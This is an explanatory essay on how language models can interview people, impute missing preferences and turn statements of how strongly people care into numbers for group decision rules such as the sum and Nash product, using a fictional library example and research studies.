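# Using language models to find out or estimate how much people care about the options in a shared decision

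## What the numbers are and what they are for

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them. It matters most when a group has to choose one option that will suit some members better than others, such as when a council sets its budget, a clinic sets its opening hours, or a company decides how its chatbot should behave. The usual methods, votes and rankings, record which option each person prefers but not how much they would mind losing, so someone with a slight preference can cast the same ballot as someone with a desperate need.

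Researchers now use language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots, to supply the missing information about how much people care about each option. A model can interview someone and turn the answers into numbers. It can also predict how that person would rate an option the interview didn't cover, or answer in place of someone who never took part. A formula then combines everyone's numbers to select one option.

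Social choice theorists, who study group decisions mathematically, long kept strength of preference out of their work on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that in the economist Kenneth Arrow's framework, it is meaningless to say that one person prefers A to B more than another prefers B to A. Part of the justification is practical, since whoever runs an election can often get only a ranking from voters. Language models weaken that reason a good deal because they make a long conversation with each of several thousand people affordable. But Arrow also proved that with three or more options, no rule that uses only rankings can satisfy a short list of modest-looking conditions, such as that unanimous preferences prevail and nobody dictates. Amartya Sen then showed that the impossibility remains even if every person supplies a full numerical scale,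 if nothing ties one person's scale to another's. So besides collecting numbers, somebody has to decide what may be compared with what, and the answer differs from one formula to the next.

### A library and three of its users

In this fictional case, a public library plans to install an AI assistant and must decide how it will handle medical and legal questions. Under option A the assistant answers directly, under B it answers with a warning, and under C it refers the person to staff. If the group doesn't agree, the library won't install the assistant. Two reasonable formulas give different results when applied to the numbers in this case.

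| | A: answers directly | B: answers with a warning | C: refers to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Chen (never interviewed) | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Sum | 17 | 16 | 12 |
| Product | 60 | 150 | 18 |

Each person's entry is a utility, a number for how good an option is for that person in their own judgment. If the group agrees on nothing, it gets no assistant. This is the disagreement outcome, and it counts as 0 on everyone's scale. Preference intensity is how much more a person values one option than another. Ana values A 4 points more than B, Ben values B 4 points more than A, and Chen values A 1 point more than B.

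*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) builds on the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in which people compare gambles as well as sure things. Under this theory, Ana's 6 for B means that she would be indifferent between getting B for certain and taking a gamble with a 60 percent chance of A and a 40 percent chance of no assistant. Ben, who gives B a 5 and C a 9, would be indifferent between B and a five-in-nine chance of C. Few interviewers would put the question to a library user in this form, and even careful questions about gambles could not establish whether Ana's 10 is more than Ben's 9. This is because if one set of utilities fits Ana's choices among gambles, so does the same set multiplied by any positive constant, or shifted up or down.

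### Rules that need only an order

A decision rule is the formula that turns everyone's utilities into one choice. Many familiar rules use only the order in which each person's utilities rank the options. Plurality counts first choices. The Borda count gives points for position, here 2, 1 and 0 for first, second and third. Pairwise majority voting compares the options two at a time. In the library example, A wins under all three rules because it has two of the three first choices, 4 Borda points to B's 3 and C's 2, and a two-to-one majority over each rival.

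Now suppose Ana likes B almost as much as A and gives it 9 instead of 6. Every ranking stays the same, so A still wins all three counts. However, B's total rises from 16 to 19, above A's 17. If the group switched from A to B, Ana and Chen would now each lose one point and Ben would gain four, but the ballots don't show this.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a version of this for the training of language models, where paid annotators usually say only which of two responses is better. In their illustration, one candidate model corrects a dangerous medical error on one question, while another has slightly nicer wording on two others. Counting wins, the better stylist leads two to one. Counting how much each improvement matters, it loses by a huge margin. (Their theorem concerns one developer's preference across many questions, and not the preferences of many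 people, but the missing information is the same.)

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much a group can lose this way. Its measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility the group could have reached to the average utility the rule delivers. Utilities run from 0 to 1. People choose with some noise, but the bigger the gap between two options for a person, the more reliably that person picks the better one. A parameter, β, sets how sharply reliability rises with the gap. The noise helps, because the share of people who pick an option carries some information about how strongly people prefer it. Even so, if each person makes a single comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below roughly β/2. At β = 5 the bound is about 2.5, so in the worst case the group gets at most about 40 percent of the average utility it could have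 reached. The Borda count does worse, with a distortion of roughly β or more.

Those are worst cases, and typical losses may be far smaller. They also depend on the assumption that consistent choices reveal strong preferences, which Whitfill and Slocum reject. Nearly everyone will choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and nearly everyone will choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice, but much more is at stake in the medical choice. The objection seems hard to resist for examples like these. If it is right, anyone who wants to know how strong people's preferences are has to collect that information separately.

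### The sum rule needs a common unit

The sum rule chooses the option with the largest total utility, Σ uᵢ(x), where uᵢ(x) is person i's utility for option x. In *Cardinal Welfarism*, a textbook chapter on such rules, Moulin considers it a great advantage that the choice doesn't depend on where each person's zero is set. Adding 10 to all of Ben's numbers raises every option's total by 10, so A still has the largest total.

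The size of Ben's unit does affect which option wins. Multiplying his numbers by 1.5 changes the totals to 17.5, 18.5 and 16.5, so B wins. Multiplying them by 3 changes the totals to 19, 26 and 30, so C wins. Ben's preferences are the same in all three versions, since he would accept the same gambles in each. The sum rule can therefore select any of the three options, depending on a multiplier that his choices do not determine.

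So the rule makes sense only if a point means the same thing for everyone. Giving everyone the same 0 to 10 scale makes the numbers look comparable, but doesn't make them so. One possible convention is to treat the gap between a person's least and most preferred options as the same size for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the concern that this is unfair, because it puts someone who is satisfied by cheap food on a par with someone who is satisfied only by caviar. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025), written for engineers who allocate water and road space, treats comparability as partly a political decision. A community may decide that an hour of delay counts the same for every commuter because everybody has 24 hours in a day. That choice is defensible, but interviewing commuters could not have settled the question.

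### The Nash product rule needs a zero

The Nash product rule chooses the option with the largest product of people's gains over the disagreement outcome, Π (uᵢ(x) − dᵢ), where dᵢ is person i's utility if there is no agreement. In the library every dᵢ is 0. Multiplying Ben's numbers by 3 triples every product, to 180, 450 and 54. B still has the largest product, and the same holds for any positive multiplier and any person.

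Nash derived the product from a question about two equally skilled, fully rational bargainers: which outcome should they expect to settle on? He imposed three conditions. No available outcome may be better for both of them. If the situation is perfectly symmetrical, they gain equally. And if some outcomes that they would not have chosen drop out, the choice stays where it was. The argument from there is short:

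- Rescale both people's gains so that the outcome with the highest product sits at (1, 1).
- No available outcome can then have gains totalling more than 2, because a lottery mixing it with (1, 1) could reach a product above 1.
- All available outcomes therefore fit inside a symmetrical square with one side on the line where gains total 2.
- If the whole square were available, symmetry and efficiency would force the choice of (1, 1). Taking away the surplus points leaves that choice alone.

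Nash's proof covers two people who may use lotteries. The library case has three people and three fixed options, so the proof does not apply directly, and using the product there extends his result.

The product rule ignores units, but its result depends on where each person's zero is set. Suppose Ben relies on the library at hours when no staff are there, so that having no assistant would be 4 points worse for him than the table assumes. All his gains rise by 4, the products become 300, 270 and 26, and A wins. The sum rule's ranking would not change, since all three totals rise by the same 4 points. Moulin finds the same sensitivity when a town chooses where along a street to put a swimming pool or a post office, because two natural ways of setting each resident's zero can lead to different sites. The product also stops making sense when an option leaves people below zero, because two losses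 multiply into an apparent gain.

Shilov and colleagues combine these requirements in one theorem, drawing on older results. If people's scales share neither a unit nor a zero, no rule satisfies two standard conditions: a unanimous preference prevails, and the comparison of two options doesn't depend on anyone's view of a third. If they relax the second condition by letting a fixed reference outcome enter every comparison, the remaining rule is the product of gains over that reference. In a traffic example, they use the flow of cars without any intervention as the reference, since drivers would return to it if talks failed. If people's scales do share a unit, the rule is the sum. If only levels are comparable, so that one can say who is worse off but not by how much, the rule is maximin, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. In the library example, maximin would choose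 B, under which nobody falls below 5.

The sum and the Nash product differ in whether they give more weight to people with more at stake. Suppose Ben is gravely ill, and everything about the assistant matters three times as much to him as to Ana. The Nash product gives him no extra weight for that, because it depends only on how each person's gains compare with one another. Anyone who wants the decision to lean towards those with the most at stake has a reason to prefer the sum, but must then defend a common unit for comparing people's utilities. Moulin thinks the right rule depends on what the utilities measure. When colleagues share a radio, he favours the product in one respect, since nobody can gain by overstating a love of music, while under the sum the radio may go to "a handful of very vocal supporters". When five boats are sinking and a rescuer can reach only one, he finds the sum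 compelling, which means going to the fullest boat. Medical questions at a library desk fall somewhere between these cases, which is arguably why neither rule feels obviously right for them.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested which rule people favour. Adults in the United States read about three equally large groups and three health proposals that changed, for instance, the cost of a medical visit, and picked the "best compromise". Where the two rules disagreed, 67 to 76 percent of answers matched the product when charts accompanied the figures, and 54 percent did so without charts. At most 18 percent matched the sum, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. The result without charts is shaky, because when both rules picked the same proposal, only 42 percent of answers without charts matched it. Asking for a "compromise" may also have nudged people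 towards even outcomes. The choice of rule may seldom matter, since the rules disagreed in only about 0.7 to 1.5 percent of cases when the researchers recast three existing datasets into this form.

### Where a number can come from

Elicitation means getting a person's utilities by asking that person. Ana might rate the three options herself, or say what she would pay to have one instead of another. Or she might talk for ten minutes about waiting three weeks for an appointment, and the eliciting model (the language model that conducts the interview or assigns the numbers) might infer that direct answers are worth a 10 to her and warnings a 6. All these methods rely on what Ana herself says about the options, but the last adds an interpretation that she may never see.

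Imputation means predicting a utility the person never stated. If the library thinks of an option D after the interviews, a model can estimate Ana's number for D from her other answers. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes a method in which a language model predicts people's ratings of statements. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports on models trained on volunteers' choices between pairs of proposals to predict citizens' policy preferences. Online consultation platforms increasingly predict missing votes. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* that such predictions can change which proposals appear to have the most support.

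Nobody interviewed Chen, so Chen's numbers are harder to get. If Chen has left some record, they can still be predicted from it. For example, *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) describes stand-ins for absent voters that rely on the options those voters approved in earlier rounds. If there is no record, the remaining option is a simulated stakeholder, a language model prompted or trained to answer as an affected person or group would. Its 6, 5 and 2 appear in the table in the same form as Ana's numbers.

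Before they turned to language models, researchers had other models vote on people's behalf, an approach called virtual democracy. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) modelled voters on self-driving-car dilemmas from the choices of 1.3 million website visitors. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) had models of a food charity's donors, recipients, volunteers and staff rank the possible destinations of each donation, then combined the rankings with a Borda count. The models in both papers scored options using a fixed list of features. *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026) turns to language models to handle preferences nobody has recorded and options nobody foresaw.

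In the library, the staff would first settle the options and what happens if they don't agree. The eliciting model would then interview Ana and Ben, turn what they said into numbers, and predict their views on anything the interviews missed. Next, it would fill in Chen's row. Before anyone applies a decision rule, somebody has to check whether the model steered the answers, whether anyone exaggerated, and whether the numbers contradict each other.

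How much an error in Chen's row matters can depend on the rule. Ana's and Ben's numbers alone give A and B 11 points each, so under the sum rule a one-point difference in Chen's numbers decides the outcome, and Chen is the only person nobody spoke to. Under the Nash product rule, B already leads A by 30 to 10, so A wins only if Chen values it more than three times as highly as B.

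## How a language model interviews someone about their preferences

When a language model interviews Ben about the library's assistant, the program keeps a record of what he has told it. It repeatedly chooses a question, reads the answer, updates the record, and decides whether to ask another. Interviewing programs differ mostly in how they keep the record and choose the questions.

In the simplest version, the only record is the transcript, which the program gives to the model with an instruction to write the next question. Other versions also keep an explicit list of guesses. In one prompt from *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), for instance, the model gets several candidate profiles of the user with a probability for each, along with the earlier questions and answers, and has to write the one question that would best reveal the user's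 preferences. For Ben, one profile might be "worried about wrong advice" and another "wants to talk to a person". Each answer would raise one probability and lower the other.

*When to Ask a Question* (2026) treats the choice of when to stop asking questions as a tradeoff for the user between answering fewer questions and getting a result closer to what they want. In its model, the program asks about k of a person's n preferences and guesses the other n − k. Most experiments avoid this choice by setting a fixed limit, such as five minutes or five questions. The tradeoff is different in a group decision, because a wrong guess about Ben can also change the outcome for Ana and Chen.

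### Kinds of question

| Kind | Example for Ben | What the answer reveals | Effort for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | What would worry you about the assistant answering medical questions? | His reasons, including ones nobody anticipated | He has to find the words |
| Invented edge case | Someone asks late at night if two medicines are safe together. Should the assistant answer? | How his reasons apply to a particular case | A quick judgement, unless the case is strange |
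| Yes or no | Would you use it for a legal question? | One fact | Very little |
| Pairwise choice | Answers with a warning, or referral to staff? | Which he prefers | Little |
| Trade-off | Would you still want staff if it meant waiting two days? | How much he would give up to get it | Probably the most, since he has to weigh two unlike things |

The model asks directly about preference intensity only when it poses a trade-off. A single pairwise choice, like a ballot, shows which option someone prefers but not how strongly, although a series of choices between bundles of features can work as a set of trade-offs. Open questions are good for finding out what to trade off, since Ben may care about something that isn't on any list of options.

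### GATE: letting the model write its own questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested the simplest version of the loop on real people. They call it generative active task elicitation, or GATE. OpenAI's GPT-4, now an old model, interviewed each person for five minutes using one of three question types: open questions, yes-or-no questions, or invented cases for the person to judge. They had first tried unrestricted conversation, but the model repeated itself or focused too much on the person's last remark and strayed from the task.

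The 388 participants each did one of three tasks:

- **Articles:** which of 16 online articles they would like to read.
- **Stolen bread:** in which of 28 situations it would be morally acceptable to steal a loaf of bread.
- **Email addresses:** which of 54 strings of text look like properly formed email addresses. This task stands for subjects on which people have only a partial idea of the rules.

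Some participants spent up to five minutes writing a description of their preferences instead of being interviewed. For the articles task, two more groups labelled real news stories. One group got stories chosen at random, and the other got stories from each of 15 clusters in turn, so that the stories were varied.

Everyone then judged the test cases, and GPT-4 used what each person had said or written to estimate the probability that they would answer yes. The score, p(correct), is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer, so a prediction of 0.8 for yes scores 0.8 if the person says yes and 0.2 if they say no. The researchers measured how far the score had risen after each minute and took the area under the resulting curve, which gives a better result to an interview that raises the score early than to one that reaches the same score later.

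Open questions did better than all the alternatives for articles and email addresses, and about as well as written descriptions for stolen bread. For email addresses, the model predicted slightly worse with written descriptions than with no information. Part of GATE's advantage was speed. Judged only by the score at the end of five minutes, GATE was generally still ahead, but often not by a statistically significant margin. When the newer GPT-4o made the predictions from the same transcripts, open questions kept their lead for articles but fell behind for email addresses.

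On a 1-to-7 scale of mental demand, participants generally rated the interviews no higher than writing a description, and they tended to find the yes-or-no questions and invented cases easier. Participants who wrote descriptions overestimated how much they had covered. In the articles task, they rated their coverage 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

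This is good evidence that a short interview can uncover preferences people would not have written down. But the score is based on yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't measure how well a model can estimate how much people care. A model could assign a 95 percent probability to Ben rejecting direct medical answers without being able to predict whether they would mildly annoy him or seriously upset him.

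Interviews like these can also get stuck on one topic. When Li and colleagues tried a smaller model, Mixtral, it scored about as well as GPT-4 overall, but one participant who mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction got more than ten questions about it. When the participant asked to talk about running, Mixtral's next question was about running as emergency preparation.

### Choosing the question that should reveal most

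The model can choose questions in a more principled way by first estimating how much each one would reduce its uncertainty. Suppose the interview has established that Ben wants referral to staff, and the model assigns equal probability to two explanations. He may fear wrong advice, in which case a warning would help a lot, or he may want to talk to a person, in which case it would hardly help.

Entropy measures this uncertainty. Its formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each explanation. A fifty-fifty split has an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has 0. The interviewer has three questions to choose from:

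- *Do you prefer staff to direct answers?* Ben would say yes under both explanations, so the expected gain is 0 bits.
- *Do you usually visit in person?* Suppose the chance of a yes is 60 percent if he wants a person and 40 percent if he fears wrong advice. Either answer moves the split only to 60–40, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits, so the gain is 0.03.
- *Would a clear warning make you comfortable with the assistant's answers?* Suppose the chance of a yes is 90 percent if he fears wrong advice and 10 percent if he wants a person. Either answer moves the split to 90–10, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The gain is 0.53.

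The interviewer asks about the warning. A second question just as sharp would then gain only about 0.21 bits on average, because there is less left to learn. At some point no question is worth Ben's time, which gives the program a reason to stop. In general, the expected information gain of a question q is

EIG(q) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | q, y)],

where θ stands for the person's preferences, y for the answer, and E for the average over the answers the person might give.

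The 90 and 10 percent in the example are invented, and a real interviewer has to get such figures from somewhere. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, divide the work between a language model and a statistical one. Their system, OPEN, works as follows:

1. The language model lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance.
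2. The statistical model gives each feature a range of possible weights, wider for the features with higher ranks.
3. It searches through pairs of options, each with two of the features, for the pair with the highest expected information gain.
4. The language model turns that pair into an ordinary question with example articles.
5. The person chooses, and the statistical model updates the weights.

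In OPEN, an option's utility is the sum of its features' weights. The chance that someone picks option a over option b is σ(u(a) − u(b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the two options have equal utility and approaches 1 as a's advantage grows. OPEN comes closer than GATE to estimating a utility, because its weights represent how much each feature counts. But it infers the size of a preference from how reliably people choose, an inference that Whitfill and Slocum reject.

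About 40 people tried each version, again for five minutes, and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of New York Times articles. The full system improved its predictions fastest. It did worse when the language model, rather than the statistical model, made predictions from the same answers, and when the language model chose the pairs without the calculation. Open questions far outperformed pairwise ones when the language model made the predictions, so restricting people to two choices seems to lose some information, but the statistical model more than made up for that loss.

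Participants in that study also ranked the ten features themselves. Those rankings predicted their choices poorly, and the learned weights predicted them better. So asking Ben to list his priorities may not be enough, even if he answers honestly.

Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, trained the language model to supply the probabilities itself. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on many people's past answers until it could predict the next one. For a new person, the model simulates the possible answers to each candidate question and picks the question that should most improve its predictions of the person's other answers. One test used a bank of 1,498 political survey questions. In each trial, the model could choose from 20 questions to help predict the person's answers to 5 others.

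Picking the best next question each time is called greedy selection. *NBQ* (2026) describes another system that selects questions this way. Greedy selection can miss a question that reveals little alone but makes a later question more informative. Wang and colleagues prove that if questions have diminishing returns, greedy selection loses at most 1/e (about 37 percent) of the information in the best set of questions, as measured by the model's own estimates. Looking several questions ahead did better than greedy selection in their experiments.

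The benefit was largest for people with unusual views. When fewer than 30 percent of people shared a person's answer to a survey question, the improvement over random questioning was five times as large as it was across all questions. This matters for group decisions because a fixed questionnaire is likely to serve people with rare needs worst. However, the calculation was harmful when the probabilities were bad. In a game of twenty questions, an untrained model that used it was almost 15 percent less accurate on hard questions than when it asked at random.

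Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, also find that knowing how preferences relate to each other matters more than choosing questions well. Their system first learns which preferences tend to go together, for example that people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. After five questions, its responses matched users' preferences 80.8 percent of the time, against 68.5 percent for a model that learned to ask questions by trial and error. Most of the gain came from the learned links between preferences, while choosing each question based on earlier answers saved about one question per interview. The users were simulated, so both systems may do worse with real people. The paper also cites a finding that when leading models tried to ask about preferences, 29 percent of attempts led to responses that fit the user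 worse than a generic one.

All these methods aim to learn about one person, which isn't quite the right goal for a group decision. In the library example, A beat B by only one point under the sum rule. Learning that Ben's utility for B was 7 instead of 5 would make B win, while learning that his utility for C was 8 instead of 9 would not change the winner, even though both discoveries could provide the same number of bits of information. An interviewer working for the group should ask him more about B, but it can only know this after hearing from the others.

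### What to ask first

Models differ in what information they pursue when left to choose, and *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) studies in simulation how those differences shape an interview. A model can also be trained to ask its questions in a more deliberate order. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) begin with a complete written profile of someone's taste in films. A large model orders the profile from general to specific and writes a question for each item. The program then deletes the items one at a time, most specific first, until nothing is left. After each deletion, a smaller model is trained to ask the question that would restore the missing item. Because an interview starts with an empty profile and reverses the deletions, the smaller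 model learns to ask about genres before directors.

The trained model recovered profiles better, but the user was again simulated. That user answered from a full profile and said "I don't know" about anything the profile lacked. A real person may instead make up an opinion on the spot.

People seem to like the general-to-specific order too. Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When and How to Ask*, showed 328 participants eight conversations in which the user's wishes ranged from vague to definite. Participants mostly chose questions about attributes, such as the kind of film, when wishes were vague, and questions about particular films when wishes were clearer. Only 21 percent thought attribute questions were sufficient in every situation, and 25 percent thought questions about particular films were. When annotators reviewed real conversations about films, they preferred a mixture of both types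 in 47 percent of the places that called for a question. These are opinions about which question looks better, and they don't establish which one gives more accurate estimates of preferences.

### How people respond to AI interviewers

Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) tested AI interviewers on a larger group of real people in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*. They randomly assigned about 1,800 people in the United States to one of three versions of a typed web survey on national problems, the economy, news and work. The first was a standard survey. In the second, a chatbot could follow each open question with one request for more detail or a more relevant answer. In the third, the chatbot sorted each answer into a category and asked the person to confirm the category.

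Requests for detail made answers more specific, and people gave reasons more often, according to coders who did not know which version each person had taken. The answers did not become more relevant or complete. The average interview took six minutes instead of three, slightly more people dropped out after the first question, and those who finished rated the experience slightly lower.

More worryingly, people in the confirmation version confirmed 96 percent of the categories the chatbot assigned to their reasons for their view of the economy, but human coders agreed with only 67 percent. People tend to say yes, so if an interviewer tells Ben that his utility for B is 5 and asks if that sounds right, he may well agree, and he might have agreed to 7 as well. A better check would be to ask Ben to choose between two cases where utilities of 5 and 7 predict different choices.

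Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, ran longer interviews in Germany about migration policy, lasting about ten minutes. They assigned 1,039 people to voice, typed chat or a choice of the two, and analysed 571. They could not match interview and survey records for about a quarter of participants, and many others dropped out, especially those assigned to voice. Responses averaged about 609 words by voice and about 300 when typed.

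Participants who finished the interview rated the interviewer as polite, clear and impartial, and most felt that the interview captured their views better than the standard questionnaire that followed. But many would prefer the questionnaire next time, particularly after a typed interview. Typed answers also grew shorter after about the tenth exchange. This makes preference intensity harder to measure, because an interview that moves from general to specific questions gets to trade-offs near the end, when people are tired.

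In pre-tests, GPT-5 lost focus and asked too many follow-up questions when given instructions that had worked for GPT-4o, so the researchers kept the older GPT-4o for typed interviews.

*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that live transcription of speech gets about 11 percent of words wrong, compared with about 5 percent for the best systems overall. Interviewers that turn speech into text also lose the speaker's tone, which can be an important clue to how strongly someone feels. Models that work on speech directly, such as the one in the German study, may reduce this problem.

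The survey experiments make a fairly strong case that AI interviewers can get people to say more and explain themselves better. They did not test whether those answers lead to accurate utilities, since no participant valued a set of options on a scale that the researchers could compare with later choices. Wuttke and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI interviews helped predict people's behaviour six months later, but predicting what someone will do doesn't show how much they would mind the alternative. Longer answers could also mislead a model that turns answers into numbers. If it took length as a sign of strong feeling, it would give more weight to people who spoke than to people who typed.

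### An interview with Ben

In this invented interview, the model begins by asking Ben what he looks for when he needs medical or legal advice. He says he wants someone who will notice if he has asked the wrong question. When the model asks for an example, Ben says he once misread the leaflet for his blood-pressure tablets, and a librarian spotted the mistake and sent him to a pharmacist.

This could mean that Ben fears wrong advice or that he values talking to a person, so the model asks whether a clear warning would make him comfortable with the assistant's answers. He says it would help a bit, but he knows he would stop reading the warnings after a week. His answer doesn't clearly support either explanation, and the model moves on to the options.

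The model asks whether he would still choose referral to staff if he had to wait until the next day, and he says he would. If the wait were a week, he would prefer an answer from the assistant with a warning attached. After some thought, he says he would switch at about three days.

Next, the model asks Ben to imagine choosing between settling for answers with a warning (B) and holding out for referral to staff (C), at the risk that the group fails to agree and the library installs nothing. Ben would settle if holding out had an even chance of success, but he would hold out if the chance were two in three. This question adapts the gamble from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory so that a library user can answer it. His answers place B between one half and two thirds of the way from no assistant to C, which is consistent with the 5 and 9 in the table.

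The model asks Ben what it should have asked about but didn't, instead of reading back a summary for him to approve. Ben says that all his answers were about medical questions, and that he would mind much less if the assistant made a mistake about a parking fine.

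## Turning statements of how much someone cares into numbers

Suppose Ben tells the eliciting model that he would really hate the assistant giving direct medical answers. The sum rule and the Nash product rule both need a number in place of that sentence. But the sentence has no unit, and people differ in how strongly they talk. Ben may say he "hates" minor annoyances, or he may rarely use the word.

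### Words as multipliers

Psychologists were measuring the strength of words like "really" decades before language models existed. Hersh and Caramazza (1976), in *A Fuzzy Set Approach to Modifiers and Vagueness in Natural Language*, describe a 1941 study in which Mosier asked people to rate words such as "unsatisfactory" and "excellent" on a scale from unfavourable to favourable. Mosier described the meaning of a word as x + i + c, where x is the part everyone shares, i depends on the individual and c depends on the context. He also found that adding "very" or "extremely" moved a word's rating further from neutral.

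Cliff (1959), in *Adverbs as Multipliers*, turned this into a formula. An adjective has a position s on the scale, an adverb has a multiplier a, and the rating of the pair is

a × s + K,

where K corrects for where the rating scale happens to put its zero. If "bad" sits at −2 and "very" multiplies by 1.25, "very bad" comes out at −2.5 before the correction. People rated combinations of 10 adverbs and 15 adjectives, and the formula predicted their ratings extremely well. It even explains why "unusually average" sounds odd. "Average" sits near zero, so multiplying it achieves nothing.

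A program could apply this formula to Ben's sentence by looking up the value for "hate" and multiplying it by the value for "really". But the formula describes how groups of people rate words, and Ben is one speaker. When Hersh and Caramazza analysed participants individually, most used phrases such as "very small" in a regular way, but one followed a more idiomatic logic. In *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones* (Bennett and Goodman, 2015), 30 people guessed the prices of a laptop, a watch and a coffee maker, each described as "expensive" with one of 40 intensifiers in front. Longer and rarer intensifiers led to higher guesses, but length and rarity explained only 1.5 percent of the variation. Adding the differences between participants and between objects raised this to 72 percent. Some of that increase must be because laptops cost more than coffee makers,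 but the result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to estimate a quantity from the adverb.

The multipliers may not be stable either. *The semantics and probabilistic pragmatics of deadjectival intensifiers* (Nouwen, 2024) shows that the strength of a word like "horribly" depends partly on the good or bad meaning of the adjective it is built from. Elsewhere, Nouwen notes that intensifiers surprisingly seem to add nothing in some experiments.

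### Rating scales vary between people too

The library could ask Ben for a number from 1 to 10 instead of interpreting his words. Ratings from different people would still be hard to compare, because some people use 1 and 10 freely while others rarely leave the range from 4 to 7.

One way to correct for differences in rating style is to stretch each person's ratings so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest becomes 10. This is the equal-gap convention from the discussion of the sum rule, and it also removes real differences in how much people care.

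Survey researchers have a subtler correction for differences in how people use rating scales, called anchoring vignettes, in which everyone rates the same few described situations. If Ben rates the annoyance of a ten-minute queue at 8 and Ana rates it at 4, a program might halve his ratings of other annoyances. That assumes the queue bothers them equally, but it may bother Ben more, for example because a bad hip makes standing painful.

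### Asking the model for a rating

The conversion that takes the least computation is to give the eliciting model the transcript and ask it to rate each option. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) describes a property search in which a model scores each home from 0 to 1 for how well it suits the user. Scoring 20 homes takes 20 judgements, whereas comparing every pair would take 190. The model also sees typical prices and sizes for the whole set, so it can judge each home against them.

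However, models tend to give middling ratings. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) compares models' ratings with those from 57 surveys, in which 9,300 people in the United States rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a new personal care product. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered as consumers with the same age, income and so on. When asked directly for a number, the models usually gave 3 and almost never 1 or 5, while the real consumers mostly gave 4 or 5. The researchers work for PyMC Labs, a data-science consultancy, and Colgate-Palmolive, and both companies could profit if simulated consumers replaced paid panels.

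The occasional 2s and 4s were still informative. Across products, the models' average ratings correlated with people's ratings about 80 percent as strongly as the ratings from one random half of the human participants correlated with those from the other half. So direct ratings can order options fairly well but be poor at showing how far apart they are. That is a serious weakness here because the sum rule and the Nash product rule depend on those distances.

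The ratings improved when the model first answered briefly in words and a second call, given examples of what each rating means, turned that answer into a number. The correlation rose to 85 percent of the human level for GPT-4o and 90 percent for Gemini, and the ratings bunched less in the middle. This two-step version is also closer to what an interviewer does with Ben, who answers in words before his answer is turned into a number.

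### Averaging over the model's probabilities

Before a language model writes a rating, it calculates a probability for each token (a word, a piece of a word or a digit) that could come next. If the program can read these probabilities, it can average over them. Suppose the model gives probability 0.2 to a rating of 3, 0.5 to 4 and 0.3 to 5. The expected rating is

0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1.

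A plain answer of "4" would not have shown that 5 was more likely than 3. The average can distinguish between two people who would both have received a 4, and random sampling doesn't change it from one run to the next.

The average can also hide a split between two readings of what Ben said, which may have been a joke. Probabilities of 0.45 on 3 and 0.55 on 5 also give 4.1, but in this case a follow-up question would help more than an average. The probabilities describe the model's uncertainty about which digit to write, not Ben's own mixed feelings. The average also assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which nobody has checked with Ben.

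Averaging is also unlikely to stop the ratings from bunching in the middle. Maier and colleagues repeated the direct ratings at a setting that makes less likely answers more frequent, and the results hardly changed. The models apparently assigned little probability to extreme ratings.

### Matching answers to anchor sentences

Maier and colleagues' own solution, semantic similarity rating, never asks a model for a number. It works as follows:

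1. The researchers write five anchor sentences, one for each rating, running from "It's very unlikely that I'd buy it" to "It's very likely that I'd buy it".
2. An embedding model turns each anchor, and the answer to be rated, into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The program measures how closely the answer's list points in the same direction as each anchor's. This is their cosine similarity.
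4. It subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them, then divides by the total so that they sum to 1.

Suppose the similarities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.50, 0.52, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.57. Subtracting 0.50 leaves 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.07, which become probabilities of 0, 0.08, 0.24, 0.40 and 0.28. The expected rating is about 3.9. Without the subtraction, all five ratings would come out almost equally likely, because an embedding model places even opposite sentences close together when they share a topic and most of their words.

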